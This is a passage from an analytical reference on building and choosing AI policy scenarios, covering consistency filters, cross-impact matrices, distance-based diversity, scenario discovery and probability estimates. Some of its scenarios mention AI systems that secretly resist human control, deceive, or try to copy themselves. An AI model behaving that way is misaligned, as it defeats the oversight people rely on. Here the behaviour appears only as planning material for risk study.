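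The centre's explanation of the front-runner exclusion describes a narrow lead as one of *at least* a year, but its table of factors defines it as *less than* a year. The exclusion makes sense only with the table's definition, since an American company could easily be more than a year ahead of both China and everyone else. Even with that definition, a Chinese front-runner would meet both conditions if "less than a year ahead" includes being behind. Applied literally, the rule would exclude a future in which China pulls a year ahead without a treaty.

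The exclusion about open models is coded backwards. In the text, it drops open models without misuse, but in the code it removes open models with *failed* guardrails, the worlds where misuse is most likely. The centre evidently followed the text, since "Decentralised mayhem" is about the misuse of an open model.

The alignment exclusion is harder to defend. If alignment matters less in a slow-moving world, the centre could reasonably have merged the versions with and without it. Instead, its rule removes only the slow worlds where researchers haven't solved alignment. In early 2025, researchers had neither solved alignment nor automated AI research, so the rule excluded the situation that existed when the centre was writing. It would probably also exclude a scenario like the British Open Frontier, which has slow progress and rogue systems.

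If the centre applied only these four exclusions, 210 of the 512 combinations would remain. Automated AI research occurs in half of the original combinations but in 168 of the remaining 210, or 80%. The rules therefore weighted the set of combinations towards fast progress before anyone had written a scenario, although the 80% doesn't measure how likely automated research is.

The centre then used its judgement to group the remaining combinations into about ten typical stories. It says it had no fixed target, but wanted no more than ten so as not to overwhelm readers. Twenty experts without direct ties to the AI industry commented on the drafts, including Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Hobbs, who worked on the Ottawa and OECD scenarios.

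Those comments changed the set. The centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but experts suggested that states might avoid direct war and stay divided for a long time. It kept both possibilities as separate endings. The final version has five scenarios with two endings each:

- Plateau ends in A Bright Winter or Decentralised Mayhem.
- Big AI, in which a few companies dominate, ends in The Agent Economy or Silicon Blackmail.
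- Diplomacy, in which a major AI incident slows development, ends in Licensed Utopia or Unstable Pause.
- Arms Race ends in Hot War, which includes an invasion of Taiwan, or Multipolar World.
- Take-off, in which AI research becomes fully autonomous, ends in The Cognitive Revolution or Loss of Control.

Branching endings are a good way to keep severe outcomes in a small set of scenarios. Readers have only five openings to learn, and they can see where a bad future separates from a better one. A ministry could test a plan up to the point where the scenario splits, then ask what it would need in each ending.

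### Cross-impact balance analysis

Morphological analysis usually marks each pair of values as compatible or incompatible. Cross-impact balance analysis records how strongly each value promotes or inhibits the others, then calculates which combinations are internally consistent. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced the method in 2006, and his textbook *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023) explains it.

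The matrix below has three uncertainties: the supply of AI chips, whether AI research is automated, and rivalry between the US and China. The numbers are invented. A positive number means that the value in the row promotes the value in the column, and a negative number means that the row value inhibits the column value. To keep the example short, nothing in it affects the supply of chips.

| | Research not automated | Research automated | Rivalry contained | Rivalry escalating |
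|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips scarce** | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Chips plentiful** | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Research not automated** | | | +2 | −2 |
| **Research automated** | | | −2 | +2 |
| **Rivalry contained** | 0 | 0 | | |
| **Rivalry escalating** | −1 | +1 | | |

Suppose a combination has scarce chips, no automated research and escalating rivalry. Adding the numbers from the rows for scarce chips and non-automated research gives contained rivalry a total of −1 + 2 = +1 and escalating rivalry a total of +1 − 2 = −1. The combination is inconsistent because its other two conditions favour contained rivalry. A combination is consistent only if, for every uncertainty, no other value has a higher total than the one it contains.

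Only two of the eight combinations pass. One has scarce chips, no automated research and contained rivalry. The other has plentiful chips, automated research and escalating rivalry. The matrix reproduces the Centre for Future Generations' judgement that rivalry does not escalate before AI research is automated.

But that result depends on how strongly the lack of automated research restrains rivalry. If the analyst lowers this effect from 2 to 1, contained and escalating rivalry both total 0 when chips are scarce and research is not automated. Both combinations then pass, including the one previously excluded. If she lowers it to 0, escalating rivalry has the higher total, and the combination with contained rivalry fails instead. Two experts who disagree about the future can see which number they disagree about, and anyone who uses the same matrix will get the same answer.

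The British scenarios could benefit from this. An annex by the Government Office for Science describes in words how the six uncertainties affect one another, and some of the effects pull in opposite directions. Low security could prompt countries to cooperate, for example, while higher capability drives them into an arms race. The office would have to decide how strong each effect is if it used a matrix.

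A large matrix takes a lot of work, however. The model of global crises in the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* has ten uncertainties with three to five values each, which gives between 59,049 and nearly ten million combinations. ScenarioWizard, a program maintained by ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* at the University of Stuttgart, can test them all. But people still have to supply between 810 and 2,250 numbers for the matrix, and the program can't check whether those numbers are right.

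The method can find severe futures that experts have neglected. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied it to a widely used set of IPCC emissions scenarios. The four main storylines varied widely in consistency, and the set underrepresented one type of future with very carbon-intensive development. In that case, the systematic search gave stronger grounds for including a damaging future than the original selection had.

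The method selects stable combinations, though, so it may be a poor fit for some disasters. A month in which two governments are losing control of their AI systems and preparing for war could be extremely unstable, but an emergency planner would still need to prepare for it. If a combination fails the consistency test, the planner should ask how long it could last rather than conclude that it can't happen.

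### When a filter deletes the wrong future

Consistency tests rule out combinations that conflict with planners' current beliefs about cause and effect. This usually helps, because it keeps planners from wasting time on incoherent scenarios. But advanced AI could change how governments, companies and machines affect one another, and a combination that had seemed impossible might then be the one planners most needed to consider.

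Ruling out US-China rivalry before AI research is automated already looks doubtful. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science wrote that more capable AI was increasingly driving arms-race dynamics "as we see today" and described China's leading developers as effectively public-private partnerships. At the time, developers were using AI to speed up key parts of their research, but the office thought full automation would probably require AI to produce original insights and master tasks whose results are hard to check.

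This doesn't prove that the excluded combination has occurred. The Centre for Future Generations requires both governments to have launched major projects, such as investing more than 10 billion dollars or nationalising companies, and the office described the leading American developers as private. The office also doesn't estimate whether AI had made research three times faster overall, the centre's threshold for automation. But rivalry was intensifying while people still did much of the research, so the combination has come close enough to occurring that a new set should include it.

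The centre also overlooks that governments can start a race because they expect AI to transform military power, even if it hasn't yet. The United States began building an atomic bomb before anyone had shown that one would work. The centre's own Plateau scenario mentions an "AI arms race narrative that dominated early 2025". The British office kept a similar combination in its Open Frontier scenario, where international tensions are high although AI hasn't fully automated research.

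Defenders of the method can reply that the centre wrote its exclusions down. A reader who disagrees with the rivalry rule can remove it and recover 42 combinations without redoing the other work, if the other three rules stay. Readers can also find coding errors, such as the reversed rule for open models. They can't check the 19 combinations that GO-Science eliminated in 2023 in this way, or a scenario that a workshop never raised. People who rely on intuition also exclude scenarios, and their exclusions are harder to inspect because they may not know they are making them.

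This is a good reason to prefer written rules, but the centre published none for grouping the remaining combinations. Some planners support this step by measuring how different the scenarios are, or by using computer searches to find futures in which a policy fails. A team that relies on judgement could at least publish which combinations it merged and why, and recheck its exclusions each time it revises the set.

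## How many scenarios are enough, and how to measure coverage

Once planners have filtered their combinations, they have to decide how many to keep. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) gives three to five as the typical number, and *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios* (Seeve, 2018) gives three to six. The government AI sets all have four or five main scenarios. Planners justify these numbers mostly by experience, and the experimental evidence for them is weak.

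### The reasons for three to six

The usual argument for small scenario sets is that people can't keep many scenarios in mind. Seeve and Vilkkumaa write that people usually struggle to compare many qualitatively different scenarios. The number of pairs to compare also grows faster than the number of scenarios, from 10 pairs with five scenarios to 45 with ten.

Workshop time also limits the number of scenarios. If a team spends 45 minutes on each, five take most of a morning and ten take a full working day. Departments may also cut a set further. The British health department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it treated advanced AI as a given.

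Some planners also avoid odd numbers, because in a set of three that runs from slow to fast progress, readers may take the middle scenario as the forecast and the other two as its margins of error. An even number doesn't stop people from looking for a forecast. The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 had four main storylines, yet *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes pressure on their authors to name a "central" or "most likely" one. They refused, and climate scientists later chose an even number of emissions pathways partly to avoid suggesting a best estimate. An odd number may also do little harm when scenarios differ in several ways. Two of the five British scenarios share the middle level of capability, so none is the obvious average.

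### What the experiments tested

Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, and all of them used students. Two tested how scenarios affect people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are worded differently, and participants rated their own decisions as better. A field study linked scenario planning to faster growth, but this may be because growing firms have more staff to spare for planning.

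Research in other settings is recent too. Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023) say their study of engineers, *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, is the first they know of to measure how scenarios affect decision quality in technology development.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) reports an experiment in which some participants worked with scenarios and others with forecasts. The scenario group chose strategies that performed well over the full range of uncertainties significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to worst-case futures. If that explanation is right, planners who leave very bad futures out of a scenario set lose much of the benefit of using scenarios.

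These studies test whether scenarios help, and their published summaries report no comparison between sets of three and sets of six or twelve. The usual range is therefore based on practical experience and the plausible idea that people lose track of long lists. That is a fair reason to keep a government-wide set short, but not to refuse a sixth scenario when the first five leave out a disaster.

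Any short scenario set leaves out most combinations of the uncertainties, so planners need a rule for choosing which to omit. Researchers have developed two main kinds of rule, which an overview by Guivarch presents as the diversity and vulnerability approaches to deep uncertainty.

### Spreading scenarios apart

The diversity approach treats each scenario as a list of scores and tries to keep the lists far apart. The simplest measure of distance adds up the differences. For two scenarios *x* and *y* with *n* uncertainties, the distance is

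*d*(*x*, *y*) = |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂| + … + |*xₙ* − *yₙ*|

A planner can then compare every possible set of the size she wants and choose the one whose two closest scenarios are farthest apart. This prevents near-duplicates, whereas maximising the total distance might allow them, because one very large gap could make up for a tiny one.

*Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (Tietje, 2005) introduced a distance measure for whole sets of scenarios and tested a selection algorithm on one large case study. In *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015) look for maximally diverse sets that still hold up when people disagree about how to define the uncertainties or what counts as diverse. CGIAR, an international partnership for agricultural research, has used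 their software for scenarios about food security and the environment.

*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) seeks to correct two common faults in scenario sets. In some sets every scenario stays close to business as usual, and others mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. Carlsen and colleagues measured an existing set of storylines and found it less diverse than it could have been.

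### The distances between the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science publishes scores but no distances between scenarios, so the distances here are this reference's own calculation from the scores in the scenario narratives. In the order capability, access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, Slow Burn scores (1, 3, 4, 1, 1, 3) and Take-Off scores (5, 2, 1, 4, 5, 1). The differences are 4, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 2, which add up to 17 out of a possible 24.

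| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| **Open Frontier** | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Augmented Growth** | | | 10 | 14 |
| **Transformation Economy** | | | | 8 |

The average distance between scenarios is 11.6, and no two are near-duplicates. The annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3, but using that score would change each of Slow Burn's distances from the other scenarios by only 1.

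A department that has time for only three scenarios can use the table to choose them. In the trio of Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, the closest two scenarios are 12 apart, farther than the closest two in any of the other nine possible trios. Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Take-Off has the largest total distance, but two of its scenarios are only 9 apart.

The health department's three scenarios have a smallest distance of 8. This doesn't make its choice wrong, since the department had decided that slow progress was not worth testing. But leaving out slow progress also excluded Open Frontier, the only scenario in which attackers generally outpace defenders. Hospitals are frequent targets of cyberattacks, so the department might want to restore that part of the scenario even if it doesn't need the rest.

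### Severe combinations that no scenario represents

The table doesn't show what lies between and around the five scenarios. At least three severe combinations have no representative:

| Missing combination | What could happen | Nearest scenario on those three scores | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 5, access 5, security 1 | Anyone can download AI that outperforms experts and use it to design a weapon | Take-Off | 3 |
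| Capability 5, access 1, security 5 | One small group controls obedient AI that nobody can match, and uses it to seize power | Transformation Economy | 3 |
| Capability 3, security 1, adoption 5 | AI of average human ability runs most essential services and slips out of control | Transformation Economy and Take-Off | 3 |

The first resembles the scenario the office dropped after 2023, and the second resembles Hyperpower from the Ottawa workshop, so experts have taken both seriously.

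All three combinations look nearly covered if the planner measures coverage by distance. Take-Off matches the first combination on capability and security and differs only on access. But access determines whether a lone attacker can use the AI. A plan to monitor a handful of companies might work in Take-Off but be useless once millions of people have the model on their own computers.

The main weakness of distance as a measure is that it gives every uncertainty equal weight. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair in the British set, although AI systems generally do what people intend in one and secretly resist control in the other. An emergency planner would probably call that the most important difference in the set. If she counted security three times, the distance between the two would rise from 8 to 14, and Slow Burn and Augmented Growth would become the closest pair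 at 11. She would then have to justify that weight, and a labour ministry would want a different one.

The result also depends on how planners divide up the uncertainties. When the office separated job losses from adoption, it added 4 to the distance between Slow Burn and Take-Off without changing either future. The calculation also gives a step from 1 to 2 the same weight as a step from 4 to 5. That is doubtful for capability, since the last step could take AI past human experts.

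Greater diversity wouldn't necessarily fix the gaps. Consider this set of five, which uses only the lowest and highest scores:

- (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)
- (5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1)
- (5, 1, 1, 5, 5, 1)
- (1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5)
- (1, 1, 5, 1, 5, 5)

Any two scenarios in the new set are at least 12 apart, compared with 8 in the British set, and the average distance is 14.4. By this measure the new set is clearly better. But it still has no scenario with top capability, open access and poor security. Its last scenario is also close to absurd, because AI causes the greatest possible loss of jobs even though people use it as little as possible. A planner who maximises distance has to remove implausible combinations first, or the method will favour them.

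### Covering every value

Seeve and Vilkkumaa point out that maximising distance can also leave out values that workshop participants considered relevant and plausible. They instead look for the smallest set of scenarios in which every value of every uncertainty appears at least once.

This gives one formal answer to how many scenarios are enough. An uncertainty with four values needs at least four scenarios, so the minimum for the whole set is the number of values in the uncertainty that has the most. The set may need more scenarios if the values don't fit together well.

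The method scores how well each pair of values fits together, from −3 to 3, and averages the scores for each combination. One awkward pair can eliminate a combination in a strict consistency test, but doesn't necessarily do so here. Among the smallest sets that include every value, the method selects the one whose lowest-scoring combination scores highest. In an example about an electricity company, it selected four scenarios that each scored 2.33 over another four with a higher average, 2.42, because two of those scored only 2. The two researchers used the method to build scenarios for the Finnish National Emergency Supply Organization, which prepares for crises.

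This rule makes severe outcomes less likely to be left out, because a value such as "AI evades human control" has to appear in at least one scenario. However, the search covers only the most consistent combinations, perhaps the best 1,000 or 10,000, and a value that appears in none of them drops out. Planners should check for missing values before they accept the result, and widen the search if a dangerous one is missing.

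The British set includes 24 of the 30 possible scores. No scenario scores 2 or 4 for capability, for example, but both ends of all six scales appear. The set therefore includes top capability, open access and the lowest security, but never in the same scenario. Even a set with all 30 scores could miss some combinations, and combinations are often what make an AI future dangerous.

### Scenario discovery

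The vulnerability approach starts from a policy and looks for futures in which it fails. *Scenario discovery* (2025), a lecture that draws on a 2010 paper by Bryant and Lempert, gives the motive. It is hard to pick a few policy-relevant scenarios in advance, and people often regard the choice as arbitrary or biased. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes scenario discovery as the use of algorithms to find the conditions that may lead to unacceptable policy outcomes. It has four steps:

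1. Simulate the policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, with different values for the uncertainties.
2. Mark each future in which the policy fails.
3. Search for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share.
4. Write a scenario around those conditions.

The usual search algorithm begins with a "box" that contains every simulated future. It cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the futures that remain, and then repeats. Each cut becomes a condition, such as "demand grows by more than 2% a year".

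Two scores describe how good a box is. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall in the box. *Density* is the share of futures in the box that are failures. The first score is called "box coverage" here because the coverage of a scenario set is much broader and concerns every future that would change a decision.

EMA Workbench's software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, which follows Bryant and Lempert's work, has an example with 882 simulated futures, 89 of which are of interest. The first box contains 45 futures, all of interest, so its density is 100% (45 ÷ 45) and its box coverage is 51% (45 ÷ 89). A box containing all 882 futures would have 100% box coverage but only 10% density.

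Planners have to trade one score against the other. A dense box makes a clear scenario, but in the tutorial's example it leaves 44 of the relevant futures unexplained. A broad box accounts for more failures but also includes many futures in which the policy works. Scenarios should also be simple, and the tutorial's box needs conditions on six uncertainties, which is a lot to fit into a story that a minister will remember.

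### An example with AI

Nobody has a reliable simulation of how AI and society will develop together, but the two scores also work with expert judgement. Suppose a government wants to prevent biological attacks by requiring AI developers to make their models refuse dangerous requests. Each of the six British uncertainties can be high or low, which gives 64 combinations. Experts decide that the policy fails if AI is highly capable and either (a) anyone can download the best models and remove the safeguards, or (b) security is poor and the safeguards don't work. This rule is invented, but a specialist could make and defend a similar judgement.

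The policy fails in 24 of the 64 combinations. Three possible scenarios describe those failures differently:

| Conditions | Combinations | Failures | Box coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High capability | 32 | 24 | 100% | 75% |
| High capability and open access | 16 | 16 | 67% | 100% |
| High capability, limited access and poor security | 8 | 8 | 33% | 100% |

The last two scenarios together cover every combination in which the policy fails and none in which it succeeds. This policy therefore needs two severe scenarios, one for each way it can fail. The British set has only one that fits, Take-Off, which belongs to the smaller group. The set has no scenario for the open-access group, which contains two-thirds of the failures. That share is a count of combinations, so it doesn't show that an open-access failure is twice as likely as the other kind.

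For a single policy, planners could decide how many severe scenarios to use by counting the distinct ways the policy can fail. A retraining programme, for example, could fail if job losses outpaced the supply of new jobs. A shared government set can't include a scenario for every weakness of every policy, so it makes more sense to choose the shared set for diversity and let each department add the one or two scenarios in which its own plans would fail.

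*Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to combine the two approaches in one optimisation method. In the biological weapons example, a planner could start with the two severe scenarios and then add others that are as different from them as possible. These would include futures where AI is too weak to help an attacker, so that officials also see what the policy costs when it isn't needed.

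In *Scenario search*, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) search simulations of complex systems for sets of scenarios that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive at once. According to *Simulation-Based Generation and Analysis of Multidimensional Future Scenarios with Time Series Clustering*, researchers have done little work on evaluating simulated scenarios after generating them.

### What these methods need to know

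Engineers have another way to shorten a list of scenarios, but it requires probabilities. *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch, 2003) keeps the subset closest to the original probability distribution, and tests this on scenarios of electricity demand. In a simple version, the error from dropping a future is its probability multiplied by its distance from the nearest one that remains. Dropping a future with a probability of 0.1% and a distance of 17 would add an error of 0.017, compared with 0.4 for one with a probability of 20% and a distance of 2. The rule would discard the rare, extreme future first, so it suits a power company's daily planning better than preparation for a catastrophe.

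Scenario discovery doesn't need probabilities, but it depends on knowing where the policy fails. A simulation can reveal failures its builders didn't expect, though only those that follow from what they put into it.

Planners can explore many futures before they have a model. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* describes two experiments, one of which began with only a list of conditions that might matter, drawn up by combining one analyst's thinking with group brainstorming. A team preparing for advanced AI could do the same and ask the people who run each service what their plan depends on. An official responsible for hospital supplies can tell that her plan fails if the ordering system stops and nobody remembers how to order by hand, even if she can't forecast AI progress.

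However, she can only mark failures that she can describe using the list. The British security score combines the danger of AI systems that evade human control with the danger of people who use AI to do harm. Two futures could both score 1 for security, one because of a deceptive system and the other because of terrorists. The distance between them on that scale would be zero, and a box defined by poor security would contain both. A plan that stops the terrorists might do nothing about the deceptive system, so a planner who cares about both should split the security uncertainty in two before measuring anything.

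## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The British, OECD and Centre for Future Generations sets don't include estimates of how likely their scenarios are. An official who reads Take-Off, in which a deceptive AI system controls critical infrastructure, can't tell whether its authors put the chance of this scenario at one in three or one in a thousand.

Each body gives its own reason for not assigning probabilities. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its report and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues cites the uncertainty about AI's course. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but chose not to because it wanted policymakers to consider each future and the decisions that could lead to it. A good method for estimating probabilities would answer the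 first two objections but not the centre's.

The British office does express some views on likelihood. In its key findings, it says that AI will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030, that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, and that adoption is rapid and extensive in most futures. A careful reader might conclude that the office considers Slow Burn, which has the lowest adoption score, less likely than some of the others, but couldn't tell by how much.

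### The exchange of 2001

Climate scientists argued over whether scenarios should carry probabilities long before anyone wrote AI scenarios for governments. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) contained 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and assigned no probabilities to them. The following year Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected that experts should supply the probabilities because decision-makers would otherwise invent their own. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), which summarises both sides, adds that decision-makers would do so without the techniques experts have for controlling known biases.

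Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur" (*Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, 2001). Nakićenović later helped Lempert and colleagues write a fuller case against consensus probabilities (*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, 2004).

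### The case against probabilities

The case rests on four claims, and some of them are much stronger than others.

**Experts have no basis for the numbers.** There are no past transitions to advanced AI to count, so experts can offer only subjective probabilities, which express how strongly they believe something. Lempert and colleagues accept that data and models can yield useful probabilities for physical quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. They find this approach less convincing for social and economic forces, which affect one another and may change character over a century.

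The record of political experts is not encouraging either. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reviews a project in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions and tracked the results for almost 20 years. Simple algorithms did better than the experts, who did better than other people. Researchers who later scored some of the project's long-range forecasts chose subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly, such as national borders, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

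This is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 13%, but it doesn't show that experts know nothing about the odds. Someone who thinks AI progress is more likely to continue than to stop tomorrow has made a rough probability judgement, and she may have good evidence for it.

**A detailed scenario is one of many similar possible futures.** If all 15,625 combinations of the British scores were equally likely, the five published scenarios would together have a probability of 0.03%. The combinations are not equally likely, but the calculation shows why "the probability of Take-Off" is ambiguous. It could mean the probability of that exact story, which is almost zero, or the probability of any future that resembles it, which depends on how close the resemblance must be.

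The British scenarios are also not mutually exclusive. The future could contain elements of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. This seems a decisive reason not to assign a probability to a whole narrative, but it hardly applies to a defined event, such as AI outperforming experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by the end of 2030.

**Users may ignore every scenario except the most likely one.** If an adviser tells a minister that Transformation Economy has a 45% probability and Take-Off 5%, the minister may prepare for Transformation Economy and forget Take-Off. Lempert and colleagues also warn of "misplaced concreteness", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Decision-makers tend to treat a probability distribution as a true measure of what will happen, even when it only summarises assumptions. They also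 tend to believe the distributions that suit their existing values and priorities.

But people drop scenarios even when none is assigned a probability. The IPCC offered six emissions scenarios in 1992, and nearly all later analyses used only one or two. A low probability also doesn't always lead officials to ignore a risk. Safety regulators and defence planners routinely prepare for dangers they consider much less than 1% likely.

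Publishing a forecast can change the probability of the event it describes. Suppose the government announces a 30% chance that attackers will use AI to shut down the power grid by 2030. Companies respond by improving their security, and no attack succeeds. The forecast might have been accurate when the government published it, but publishing it helped lower the risk. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) consider this kind of human reaction largely unpredictable.

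As a partial remedy, they also propose combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which measure how likely something is if something else is true. The British scenarios already assume no new British policy, so any probabilities attached to them could make the same assumption. That wouldn't remove the problem of how the US or Chinese government might react.

### The case for probabilities

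Schneider's main prediction came true quickly. In 2001, climate modellers who wanted to calculate the odds of different amounts of warming had no probabilities for the IPCC's emissions scenarios, so they treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely.

Weighting scenarios equally makes the probability of an outcome depend on how many scenarios of that kind the set includes, so it isn't neutral. An official who gave equal weight to the British scenarios would put the chance of the fastest progress at 20%, because Take-Off is one of five. With the four main OECD scenarios, she would get 25%. With the Ottawa workshop's set, she would get 60% for superintelligence, which appears in three of the five scenarios. Differences in how these sets define fast progress can't account for such a gap.

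Leaving out probabilities also makes it hard to set budgets, because a department must still choose what to spend its money on. Suppose it has £10 million, which could prevent either a £200 million loss in a future like Take-Off or a £50 million loss in a future like Transformation Economy. If the probabilities are 5% and 40%, the expected savings are £10 million and £20 million, and the department should prepare for Transformation Economy. If the probability of the Take-Off future is 20% instead, the expected saving there rises to £40 million, and the department should prepare for that future.

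Opponents can reply that departments should look for measures that help in both futures. That is good advice when such measures exist and are affordable, but a department that buys them will still have to decide how to spend the rest of its budget.

Scenarios that don't state how likely they are can also mislead readers. Some will assume that a vivid disaster must be fairly likely because a government chose to write about it, while others will dismiss it as "only a scenario". In climate research, some scientists began describing a fossil-intensive scenario as business as usual, although it had not been presented as the most likely outcome. The highest emissions pathway later caused a similar dispute.

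The EDHEC Climate Institute argues that climate scenarios without probabilities are of limited use for decisions that depend on risk. Its researchers used 5,905 published estimates of the economic damage from carbon emissions, taken from 207 studies, to estimate how likely different amounts of warming are by 2100. Two methods gave consistent results, with a median warming of about 2.7°C, but both used the same collection of estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. AI planners have no comparable collection of estimates from which to calculate probabilities.

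### Why detailed stories seem too likely

If governments ask for probabilities, they should avoid asking right after people read a detailed scenario, because readers then tend to overestimate its chances.

One cause is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1982 at a conference of professional forecasters. Some participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. That can't be right, because every future with both events also includes a suspension. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made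 it easier to imagine.

An AI scenario works in the same way. Here are some invented probabilities:

| Claim | Chance, given the claims above it | Chance that all the claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms experts by 2030 | 30% | 30% |
| The leading system has hidden goals | 50% | 15% |
| It controls critical infrastructure | 40% | 6% |
| A leaked memo shows that it tried to copy itself | 50% | 3% |

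The memo makes the story more convincing but halves its probability, from 6% to 3%. A reader who remembers the memo best may think the danger is greater than 6%.

In the related unpacking effect, people usually give a higher total when they estimate the parts of an event separately than when they estimate the whole. For example, an official might put the chance that AI causes a national failure of essential services at 10%. Asked about separate causes, she might say 5% for a deceptive system, 7% for hackers, 6% for a software error and 4% for operators who trust the AI too much. If each failure has only one main cause, those figures imply an overall chance of 22%.

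Her answers contradict each other, but that alone doesn't show which is wrong. She may have forgotten about software errors when she said 10%, or she may have overestimated each cause because it was easy to picture. Planners who worry about overlooked disasters should take the first possibility seriously. Breaking a broad danger into specific causes helps planners find them, even if the resulting probabilities are unreliable.

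### Tetlock's scenario experiments

Tetlock tested what happens when experts work through scenarios in detail. In experiments described in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists considered possible futures for Japan and for Canada, which might have broken up if Quebec had left. They judged broad outcomes and worked through specific ways those outcomes could come about.

The scenarios made many futures seem more plausible at once, and after the exercises the experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. If someone gives five such futures a 30% chance each, the total is 150%, so at least some of the figures must be too high.

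The effect was strongest among the experts whom Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily doubt their own. LeCompte notes in a review of *Expert Political Judgment* that foxes consistently forecast better than "hedgehogs", who hold firmly to one doctrine. Here, a habit of mind that usually helps forecasters made the foxes easier to mislead, because they could see how each story might come true and gave it some credit for that.

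In AI workshops, the officials most willing to take five strange futures seriously may also be the ones who overestimate the probability of each. Scenarios are still worth reading, because they are partly meant to make neglected futures easier to imagine. But a workshop that wants probabilities should collect them before anyone reads the narratives, define outcomes that can't overlap and make the figures add up to 100%. Organisers of a later forecasting tournament taught some participants to explore new futures while keeping their totals from exceeding 100%, so planners can do both.

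### How far estimates of AI catastrophe diverge

Even careful forecasters disagree about the worst outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. It brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range political and economic questions. They estimated the chances of disaster by 2100, and the median answers for AI were:

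| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to bring the estimates closer. Nobody knows which group to trust, because the superforecasters had proved their skill on questions that resolved within a few years, and the AI experts may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

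AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The median also rose to 10% when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so this probability should have been lower than the general one. Different researchers answered each version, so chance may explain some of the difference, but it looks a lot like the conjunction fallacy. A government that commissioned such a survey could double its estimate by adding a few words to the question.

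Both exercises predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of how much informed people disagree than of what they believe today. By March 2026, the median economist, AI company employee, policy researcher, skilled forecaster and member of the public all expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US economic growth of about 2.5%. This agreement about the near future doesn't settle the matter either, because a median doesn't show how many people in each group fear something much worse.

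### Ranges, words and broad classes

The simplest compromise between giving an exact probability and giving none is to give a range. The IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* mentions a proposal to give ranges with probabilities a separate name, because they fall between scenarios and forecasts. Under the proposal, planners must also acknowledge that important uncertainties remain outside the range. For AI, an honest range may run from below 1% to above 10%, but even that gives a minister reason not to treat the danger as either impossible or expected.

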